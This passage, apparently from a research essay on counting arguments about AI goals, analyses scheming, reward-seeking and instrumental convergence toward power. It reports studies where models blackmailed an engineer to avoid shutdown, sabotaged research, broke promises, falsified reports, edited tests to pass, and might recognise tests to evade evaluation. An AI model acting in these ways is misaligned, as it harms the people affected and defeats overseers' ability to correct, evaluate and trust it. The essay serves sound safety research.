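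This is a strong objection to using the theorems on their own. Thorstad also complains that the theorems treat AI systems as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. That complaint is less decisive, because an agent could understand moral reasons without caring about them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this, but says the theorems don't supply the argument.

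Showing that an AI's goals are somewhat wrong also doesn't show that it would disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. But to disempower humanity, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that achievable gains would outweigh the disempowerment. He grants that training can produce unintended goals, but says that no known example comes close to misalignment this severe.

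Alex Turner has since turned against these arguments. He describes his 2019 paper and a later one with Prasad Tadepalli as irrelevant counting arguments, and regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving such theorems. The proofs in the 2019 paper are about agents that maximise reward. Turner now stresses that in current training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly an experience changes the network's parameters, so the trained system may not be trying to get reward. In the later paper, he and Tadepalli had speculated that changing the reward function would change a trained system's internal goals, and that most reward functions would therefore produce systems that seek power. Even if that is true, developers don't choose reward functions at random. To predict what a trained system will do, we would still need to know which goals their choices tend to produce, a question Turner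 also raised about volumes of parameter space.

### Agents that could gain near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it likes best, so no position can be better for it, whatever its utility function. This conclusion doesn't depend on counting goals or on how we list the outcomes. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because a small reduction in what an agent can achieve makes only a small difference to its expected utility.

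Whether the agent tries to gain such power depends on its chance of success and on the utility it could expect without trying. Suppose its utility would be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If it could expect 0.6 without trying, it should try only if the probability of success is above 60 per cent. An agent that is hard to please might expect only 0.05 without trying, so a chance of just over 5 per cent would be enough. The distribution of utilities therefore still matters unless success is nearly certain. Tarsney expects the thesis to be relatively uninformative about AI systems in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is usually risky.

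An agent's power also doesn't always come at others' expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and no one loses anything by it. Conflict is more likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome, not how it comes about. Gallow prefers to include the agent's own actions in the description of a world. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to take over the world, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards. If an agent values an outcome less because of how it gained power, even absolute power may not be worth seeking.

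Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems natural to suppose that an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it. If so, random agents could still be more likely than not to choose positions with more power. But this reply again uses the principle of indifference, and it would not apply to a system whose developers had trained it to avoid seeking power. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI systems as anything close to random.

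## Weaker counting arguments

Few people who expect AI systems to have bad goals think that training draws goals at random. Carlsmith, for example, treats the number of bad goals as a reason to take scheming seriously, but doesn't calculate a probability from it. Others argue that we don't have to agree on a measure, because friendly goals are rare on every reasonable one.

### The hazy counting argument

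Carlsmith calls the version that persuades him the "hazy counting argument":

1. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals.
2. So without a strong reason to think that training won't select a schemer, we should give the possibility substantive weight.

Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is unprincipled and informal. He uses the number of goals only to help identify which possibilities deserve attention. A model could also, in principle, try to score well because it wants its developers to get pay rises. Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because it depends on one peculiar goal, whereas many different goals could lead to scheming.

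He also suspects that his intuition may come partly from deferring to people around him who take scheming seriously. This is a weakness, because without a rule for turning numbers of goals into weights, the argument rests on that intuition.

### Bob's restaurant

In February 2024, Carlsmith expanded his comparison with restaurants in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In his example, Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes. Carlsmith thinks the probability that Bob ate Chinese food should be "hefty", even though we don't believe he picked a restaurant at random.

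If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability is 1,000/1,101, or about 0.91. If Bob first picks a cuisine, and the three cuisines are equally likely, it is 1/3. If we think he is equally likely to choose either way, it is about 0.62. All of these are substantial, but the 1/3 depends on how many cuisines we list. With ten, it would be 1/10. Carlsmith accepts that "hefty" is the wrong answer on some ways of dividing the possibilities.

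The number of restaurants could still matter for the reason he gives in his report, that a cuisine with more restaurants has more variation in quality. Suppose Bob always goes to the restaurant he would enjoy most, and quality has the same bell-shaped distribution for every cuisine. On average, the best of 1,000 restaurants is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5. A general preference for Mexican food of about 0.7 standard deviations would therefore cancel the tenfold difference in numbers.

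The same calculation applies to training if it selects whichever model scores best. The best of 2^100 models would be only about 11.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a handicap of that size shared by all schemers would cancel even a numerical advantage of 2^100 to 1. This assumes that models' scores vary independently. If all schemers do the same extra reasoning and get the same score whatever their final goal, adding more of them doesn't raise their best score.

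The 1,000 Chinese restaurants are also evidence that people in the city like Chinese food, because owners open restaurants where they expect customers. This is another reason to guess that Bob ate Chinese food, but it doesn't carry over to AI. SGD had no influence on the list of goals we can think of, so the length of that list isn't evidence of what SGD favours.

### Whether it was reasonable to expect overfitting

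Belrose and Pope think their parody argument about overfitting also refutes the hazy argument. There seem to be many ways for a network to overfit, so the same reasoning would have given substantive weight to overfitting, yet networks generalise.

Carlsmith replies that it did deserve substantive weight before the evidence came in. He imagines that Bob also went out for entertainment last week, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We would have guessed the cinema, but we learn that he played golf. This shows Bob likes golf, but Carlsmith doesn't think it should much change our guess about the restaurant.

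A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, but a failure still counts against the method behind it, by an amount that depends on the probability the method assigned. If the hazy argument had given overfitting a probability of 0.9, and someone who ignored the count had given it 0.5, then the actual result, no overfitting, had a probability of 0.1 on the first forecast and 0.5 on the second. That is a likelihood ratio of 5 against the hazy argument. If the argument had given overfitting only 0.3, the result would count slightly in its favour. Since "substantive weight" covers both 0.9 and 0.3, the success of ordinary networks can hardly refute the argument. The same vagueness makes the argument less informative about scheming.

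The absence of overfitting would be better evidence against scheming if it showed that SGD has a preference that schemers don't satisfy. If we had seen Bob search for Mexican restaurants in another city full of Chinese ones, we would change our guess about Saturday. Carlsmith asks what SGD's preference would be. SGD might favour networks that behave alike on old and new data, but a schemer arguably does so, since it pursues the same goal on both. It might favour simplicity, but some people expect schemers because their goals can be simple.

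### A murderer and a white room

Carlsmith also challenges critics of the principle of indifference with two cases where equal probabilities are tempting even though, unlike with dice, nobody has designed a random process. In one, a town has 1,000 people, one of them is a murderer, and the question is how likely it is to be Mortimer P. Snodgrass. In the other, you wake up in one of 1,000 white rooms, and the question is how likely it is to be number 734. Critics would need to explain why 1 in 1,000 looks right in these cases and why that explanation doesn't extend to AI goals.

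Belrose replied to the murder case that a detective who uses demographic information about murderers will do better than one who suspects everyone equally, and that a neural network that learned to predict the killer would use such information too. With no information at all, the network would learn to give each person the same probability, but only because its training scored predictions about people rather than about some other division of the possibilities. We divide the possibilities by person because we care about convicting the guilty person and sparing the innocent, but there is no similarly privileged way to divide up possible goals.

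This explains how we score predictions, but not what makes them accurate. Suppose the police only want to know which house to search. Other things equal, they should still prefer a house with eight adults to a house with one, because any of the eight could be the murderer. Counting people works because individuals commit murders, not because we care which individual did it. Belrose's conclusion still holds, because training adjusts parameters, and we don't know of any way to divide goals into units that training is equally likely to produce.

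We can justify equal probabilities for the white rooms by symmetry because, as with the three doors, we could swap any two room numbers without changing anything we know. The same may be true of some goals. If we learned that a system was a schemer, we might have no reason to think that it wanted paperclips rather than staples. But we can't swap schemers with helpful systems, because they differ in ways that might affect which one SGD produces, as Carlsmith himself points out.

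Suppose we change the murder case so that we don't know whether the death was a murder or an accident. If it was a murder, we may suspect each of the town's 1,000 people equally. But this doesn't make murder 1,000 times as probable as an accident, and we wouldn't halve the probability of murder if the town had half as many people. Similarly, someone can treat all of a schemer's possible goals as equally likely and still assign any probability to the system being a schemer.

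### Friendly goals on every reasonable measure

The claim about all reasonable measures appears in a later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. One reader asked what counting contributes once we give some goals more weight than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess at its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6. With a uniform prior, the values from 0.57 to 0.63 get about 95 per cent of the probability, although they make up only 6 per cent of the range. Another reader agreed that we always need a measure, but replied that AI ends up caring about something other than human values on every measure that seems reasonable or that we can define reasonably well.

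A claim of this form can avoid the usual problem with indifference. Bertrand's three methods give different probabilities that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle, but all three give a probability of at least 0.9 that it is longer than three tenths of the radius. Someone who is sure that one of the three is right can accept that lower bound without knowing which. The claim about goals could work in the same way if we could say which measures are reasonable.

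The 2026 essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* led to a debate about counting AI goals. Its author used the chord problem to object that "random" has no definite meaning until we know how the selection works. The author also compared describing future AI systems by their goals to drawing the globe on a flat map. Africa's area is about 14 times Greenland's, but the two look almost the same size on a Mercator map, and a description in terms of goals might distort the share of friendly systems just as badly.

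A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level. We could spread our uncertainty over many different spaces, and minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The commenter also asked whether ignorance should lead us to assign a 50 per cent chance to an AI that spends its time building anime cat-girls. If we wrote value functions as strings of bits and drew one at random, giving shorter strings more weight, the commenter would bet 999,999 to 1 against that result. To make it likely, we would have to build a lot of specific information into the weighting.

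The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". This reply works well against the phrase "almost none", because saying that few spaces favour friendly minds requires a measure over spaces, and the same regress undermined meta-indifference about chords. It is weaker against the bit-string example, which specifies a fairly definite way of weighting goals. The author partly accepted that example but doubted that any single way of writing value functions is privileged.

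The author also had a different reason to doubt that an AI would want to build cat-girls. From what we know about the economy and the culture of AI companies, they would probably select against such an AI. This reason doesn't count against friendly goals in the same way, because companies want systems that help their users. Two goals that are equally rare on a measure can therefore have very different probabilities.

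The two also disagreed about whether to assign a probability at all. The author preferred something like an imprecise credence. The commenter proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, in an imaginary world where you are safe either way. Refusing the bet seems absurd, and the commenter thought that accepting it implied a probability distribution. But accepting it shows only that you put the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. The author would accept bets at extreme odds and decline those near even odds, which is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

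The author's comparison with legs is relevant to this claim too. Few possible DNA sequences produce legs, yet legs are common among animals, so an outcome can have a small share on a reasonable-looking measure and still be highly probable. However, natural selection can act on legs directly, because an animal without them moves differently, whereas a schemer and a friendly system behave alike in training. The author concluded only that we don't really know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

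### What "reasonable" has to exclude

Some measures give friendly goals a large share, such as one that weights each goal by how often human writing presents it as admirable. The commenter would probably call this measure ad hoc because it builds in information about people, but developers build such information into AI systems too. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith considers the premise that AI systems built with current techniques would most want a world basically valueless to humans. He isn't sure this is true, and notes that pretraining relies on a vast amount of human content.

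Friendly goals may well be rare on every "reasonable" measure if that term excludes all measures that contain information about people. But the remaining measures leave out something we know about how companies make AI systems. If we count measures that take account of the training data as reasonable, we can't tell how rare friendly goals are without evidence about what training does with the data.

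Training can add information gradually, as natural selection does in Gyges's comparison, so the amount of information that a friendly goal requires is not a decisive obstacle. Suppose it took 1,000 bits to specify a friendly goal. The chance of getting them all right by tossing coins would be 2^−1000, or about 1 in 10^301. Yet 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of plain text, and language models train on trillions of words. It is harder to tell whether those words, and the training that follows, favour systems with friendly goals over systems that imitate them.

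The claim also depends on excluding measures that give most of the weight to modest goals. A system that wanted only to finish its current task wouldn't share human values, but it might have little use for power. One critic of a similar argument complained that it is circular to assume that goals are unlimited in scope by default and then conclude that nearly all goals lead to disaster. So even if most goals differ from ours on every reasonable measure, it doesn't follow that most are dangerous.

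Both the hazy argument and the claim about measures contrast specific goals with a wide variety of others. Without a measure, we can infer from specificity only that adding a requirement never makes a description more probable, so "helpful and honest" can't be more probable than "helpful". This doesn't show whether friendly systems or schemers are more probable, because neither description is the other with a requirement added.

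We also can't infer that a friendly goal is improbable just because it must meet a long list of requirements. Suppose there are ten conditions, and training satisfies each with a probability of 0.9. If the conditions are independent, the probability of satisfying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If they are always satisfied or failed together, it is 0.9. If every system fails exactly one of them, it is zero. To choose between these figures, we need to know how satisfying one condition in training affects the chance of satisfying the others.

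### Belrose and Pope's estimate

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope find the main arguments for scheming seriously lacking and conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Belrose later said that the counting argument fails once we agree that the principle of indifference is invalid.

But if we reject the principle of indifference, we can't use it to justify 50 per cent, and we still need another justification for 0.1 per cent. One could argue that scheming is improbable because it is so specific, requiring a long-term goal, an understanding of training and a plan that connects the two. The same appeal to specificity makes friendly goals seem improbable, and it has the same weakness here, since training on long and complicated tasks might produce all three together.

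Some commenters thought human behaviour was enough to make scheming worth considering, because job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives when others are selecting among them. A critic replied that a table of stored answers can also be under pressure to give good outputs, so we would need to show that similar causes operate in people and in AI systems. The objection is a reason to be cautious about the comparison, but it doesn't make scheming improbable.

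Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about training. Besides the bias towards functions that change little when their inputs change, they argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. They add that the brain's language areas don't pretend to process language in pursuit of a hidden objective. The argument about shallow networks is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since each step can build on the text of earlier ones. The comparison with brain areas is limited because people do scheme, and the worry is about systems that pursue goals as whole people do.

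Lowering Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent (odds of 1:3) to 0.1 per cent (odds of 1:999) would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 333 against scheming. Four independent pieces of evidence could supply this if each had a ratio of about 4.3. But several of Belrose and Pope's points concern the kinds of function that networks learn easily, so they are probably not independent.

Part of the gap may come from Carlsmith's assumption that the system has coherent goals. But even if only one system in ten had such goals, and no others could scheme, his figure would still be 25 times Belrose and Pope's.

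An estimate this low also leaves little room for error in the reasoning behind it. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that the evidence rules out spontaneous scheming, and would otherwise give scheming a probability of 10 per cent. Your overall probability is then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. To get down to 0.1 per cent, you would have to be 99 per cent sure, which is hard to justify with evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

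Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar objection in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agreed that the strict counting argument is very weak, but thought the hazy one provided weak evidence rather than none. Belrose replied that it is fine to write "no evidence" when the amount is negligible. Barnett nevertheless rejected the figure of 0.1 per cent, because he thought it was too early to be so confident about how future systems would behave.

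He also found the estimate hard to interpret, because scheming ranges from mild deception to attempts to seize power and it is unclear what counts as "spontaneous". He thought scheming would more plausibly arise because developers might unintentionally reward systems that scheme over honest ones. Belrose saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal for how it would happen. But if "spontaneous" excludes scheming that training rewards by mistake, even a correct estimate of 0.1 per cent would leave out the route that Barnett considers more likely.

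## Evidence about the goals that training produces

People who count possible goals differently start with different priors, but enough evidence can bring them to nearly the same conclusion, because Bayes's theorem multiplies everyone's odds by the same likelihood ratio. Suppose one person gives a system a probability of 1/2 of having a good goal and another gives it 1/1024. Both figures come from the example with welfare weights, where different lists produced different probabilities. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 1,023. The table shows their probabilities after evidence of different strengths.

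| Likelihood ratio in favour of a good goal | Starting from 1/2 | Starting from 1/1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The first person's odds are always 1,023 times the second's, but strong enough evidence brings both probabilities so close to 1 that the difference between their priors hardly matters. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, are enough to reach the third row. If the ratio is 1, neither person's probability changes, however many observations they make.

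### What good behaviour in training rules out

A schemer behaves well in training by definition, so good behaviour there is about as probable from a schemer as from a helpful system. But it is evidence against systems that pursue harmful goals openly. Suppose we start with probabilities of 0.3 for a helpful system, 0.1 for a schemer and 0.6 for an openly harmful system, and training then eliminates the last possibility. The probability of a helpful system rises to 0.75 and that of a schemer to 0.25, and the odds between them are still 3 to 1.

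The likelihood ratio may not be exactly 1. A schemer might misjudge what its developers want, or try to gain power too early. But a helpful system also makes mistakes, and a schemer has a strong reason to avoid any that would reveal its goal. To tell the two apart, we need evidence from situations where they would act differently, or from experiments on which goals training produces when several fit the data equally well.

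### Agents that learned to go right

An early experiment of the second kind used CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gave the only reward. The layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

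The agents did much better at going for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomisation helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

We would expect neither result from a uniform draw over goals. If training had been equally likely to instil "get the coin" and "go right", about half of the original agents would have gone for the coin. But the agents behaved consistently when Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. Under a uniform draw over these two goals, the probability that ten agents would all go right is 1 in 1,024.

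Assigning equal probabilities over a longer list of goals predicts the results no better. The agents that saw a few randomly placed coins in training could have learned to fetch the coin only in levels that looked like those few, and to go right everywhere else. Countless other such rules fit the training levels, so a uniform draw from them would almost never have produced agents that fetch coins in new levels. Training was strongly biased towards the wrong goal when the coin never moved, and towards the intended one when it sometimes did.

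Correcting a bias can take many more examples in other tasks. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on the corner's location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

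Moving the coin worked because an agent that only went right then lost reward. This remedy may not remove schemers.

### What fills the gaps in training

CoinRun agents start from random parameters, whereas a language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing before its developers begin to shape its behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examined how this affects Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed somebody for a crime.

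Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's safety or capabilities training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that it arose mainly because the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so models that had to act on their own fell back on text about AI systems in their training data, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

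They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 | 15 |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 | 3 |
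| A larger set of these | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1 |

The last row is the most informative about how goals generalise. In the advice data, a person asks what to do and Claude answers, whereas in the tests Claude has to act. If training picked at random from all the behaviours that fit the advice data, the data would not have affected blackmail, for the same reason that a uniform distribution over functions makes learning to add impossible. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten the answers to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

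In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results favour the hypothesis that models learn whole characters from text, and that training a model on part of a character leads it to adopt much of the rest. Barnett and colleagues hold a similar view, that training instils values as upbringing does. This effect can also work against developers, because the characters a model has learned include AI systems that resort to blackmail.

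The evidence is weaker on whether the resulting values are sincere, because a model that had learned which kinds of reasoning Anthropic approves of would also do better on the tests. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used the broader methods.

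### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly why models behave as they do. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the score behaves like one that cares about the developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about each:

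1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented articles, memos and similar documents.
2. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The second copy's documents reverse this.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning these preferences.
4. If each copy tended to use the style that its own documents attributed to the grader, they concluded that the model was following the grader.

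The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaved, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party but gave mixed results for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the model's behavior changed much less over the run.

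Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty (%) |
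|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The two versions differed similarly in a second test, which gave them a reason to falsify a report.

The late version's behaviour is strong evidence against some hypotheses about its goals, at least in tasks like these. If its goal were to do what OpenAI's leadership wants, it would have broken its promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished, but it did so less often. If its goal were simply to finish tasks, it would have broken its promise about equally often in both cases.

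The experiment doesn't separate Carlsmith's reward seeker from his schemer, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. So it's hard to say whether we should have expected the result from a uniform draw over goals. If the model wants approval for its own sake, it has a very specific goal that a draw from a long list would almost never produce. If it wants approval as a means, the result is what we would expect if schemers made up most of the list. But a draw from a fixed list doesn't explain why reward-seeking increased during training.

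The growth makes more sense if reinforcement learning itself favours attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues found further evidence for this in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted the choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. This supports Barnett's suggestion that developers may produce bad goals by unintentionally rewarding the wrong behaviour.

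The effect may not be general, since the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method needs a lot of adjustment, which makes negative results on a new model hard to interpret.

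### Starting frequency and selection

Experiments on finished models show which tendencies training produced, and some researchers are trying to predict these tendencies from the training process. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training makes a pattern of thinking more common to the extent that the pattern leads to reinforced behaviour, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was initially. This resembles Bayes's theorem, with reward in the role of evidence.

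The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts numbers on a similar idea. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show a certain behaviour. Let Ā be the behaviour's average advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average for attempts at the same task, measured in standard deviations. After each batch of attempts, the behaviour's log-weight, which controls how often the model produces it, changes by

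Δθ = κη·π·Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Now suppose the behaviour earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives. Advantages average to zero over all attempts, so Ā = (1 − π)·g, and the behaviour's log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

π·(1 − π)·g

With the same g, a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts gains probability about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1 per cent of them. A behaviour that the model never tries gains none, however highly the grader would have rewarded it. In Carlsmith's 2^100 example, training halves the odds at every step no matter how rare the better alternative is, but reinforcement learning can't do this because its speed depends on how often the model tries that alternative.

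The report compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. It bases its predictions on the model just before reinforcement learning, after the model had learned from example answers. A behaviour's frequency at that point helped to predict its final frequency, but reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. Predictions that also used the behaviour's advantage were more accurate.

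If we extend this rule from behaviours to goals, a schemer and a helpful system that always earn the same reward have g = 0. Reinforcement learning would then not systematically favour either, and their odds would depend on how common each tendency was before it began. These odds are still a prior in the sense that they come before the reward, but they are a fact about the model and don't come from dividing probability equally among a list of possible goals.

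Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training procedures and models. Researchers can use such measurements to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. In these terms, a uniform draw over goals is a special case in which every goal starts out equally common and training puts no pressure on any of them.

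In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at first, provided that the training tasks are varied enough. This is because a habit that works in one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can help in all of them. Each tenfold fall in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety for it to dominate. If real training works this way, more variety would make reward-seeking more likely, even though it removed the unintended goal "go right" in CoinRun.

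Selection can also leave several goals tied. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and says there is no special reason to expect reward seekers over the others. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because some training techniques let well-intentioned models score almost as well. When several motivations do equally well, the result again depends on how likely each was at the start.

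### Tests that models recognise

Evidence from tests is weaker if a schemer can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a helpful system passes every test, while a schemer recognises 90 per cent of tests and passes only those. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so it takes 66 passes to reach a combined ratio of 1,024. If the schemer recognises 99 per cent of tests, it takes 690 passes. These figures assume that the schemer recognises each test independently. If it recognises the tests by a feature they all share, further tests with that feature add no evidence.

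Current models recognise some tests. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 in the prompt what the grader and users each preferred, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. They used invented documents partly to avoid this problem, but they aren't sure the method will keep working, because more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

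Evidence from inside the network may be harder for a model to control. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two Claude models. In about 5 per cent of the Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes that Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the model uses information about its grader, but both a reward seeker and a schemer would do so.

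### From present systems to stronger ones

Most of the evidence comes from systems weaker than those the counting arguments are about. Højmark and colleagues relied mainly on short programming tasks. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. They write that nobody has yet solved how to align superintelligent systems, and that their own methods may not keep working as models improve. Apollo Research explains in *Apollo Update May 2026* that it now gives tests of current models second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

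This doubt also brings back the disagreement about priors. Suppose the two people in the first example have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of good goals, but each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has no bearing on a much stronger system. In that case they would fall back on their priors. Their probabilities that the stronger system has a good goal are

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95

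0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.45

More evidence of the same kind could raise the second figure to about 0.90, but it could not raise the first above 0.95. The remaining difference comes entirely from their priors. To reduce it, they would need evidence that results carry over from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could, for example, provide this evidence if they measured the pressures in training and correctly predicted a stronger model's tendencies before it was trained.
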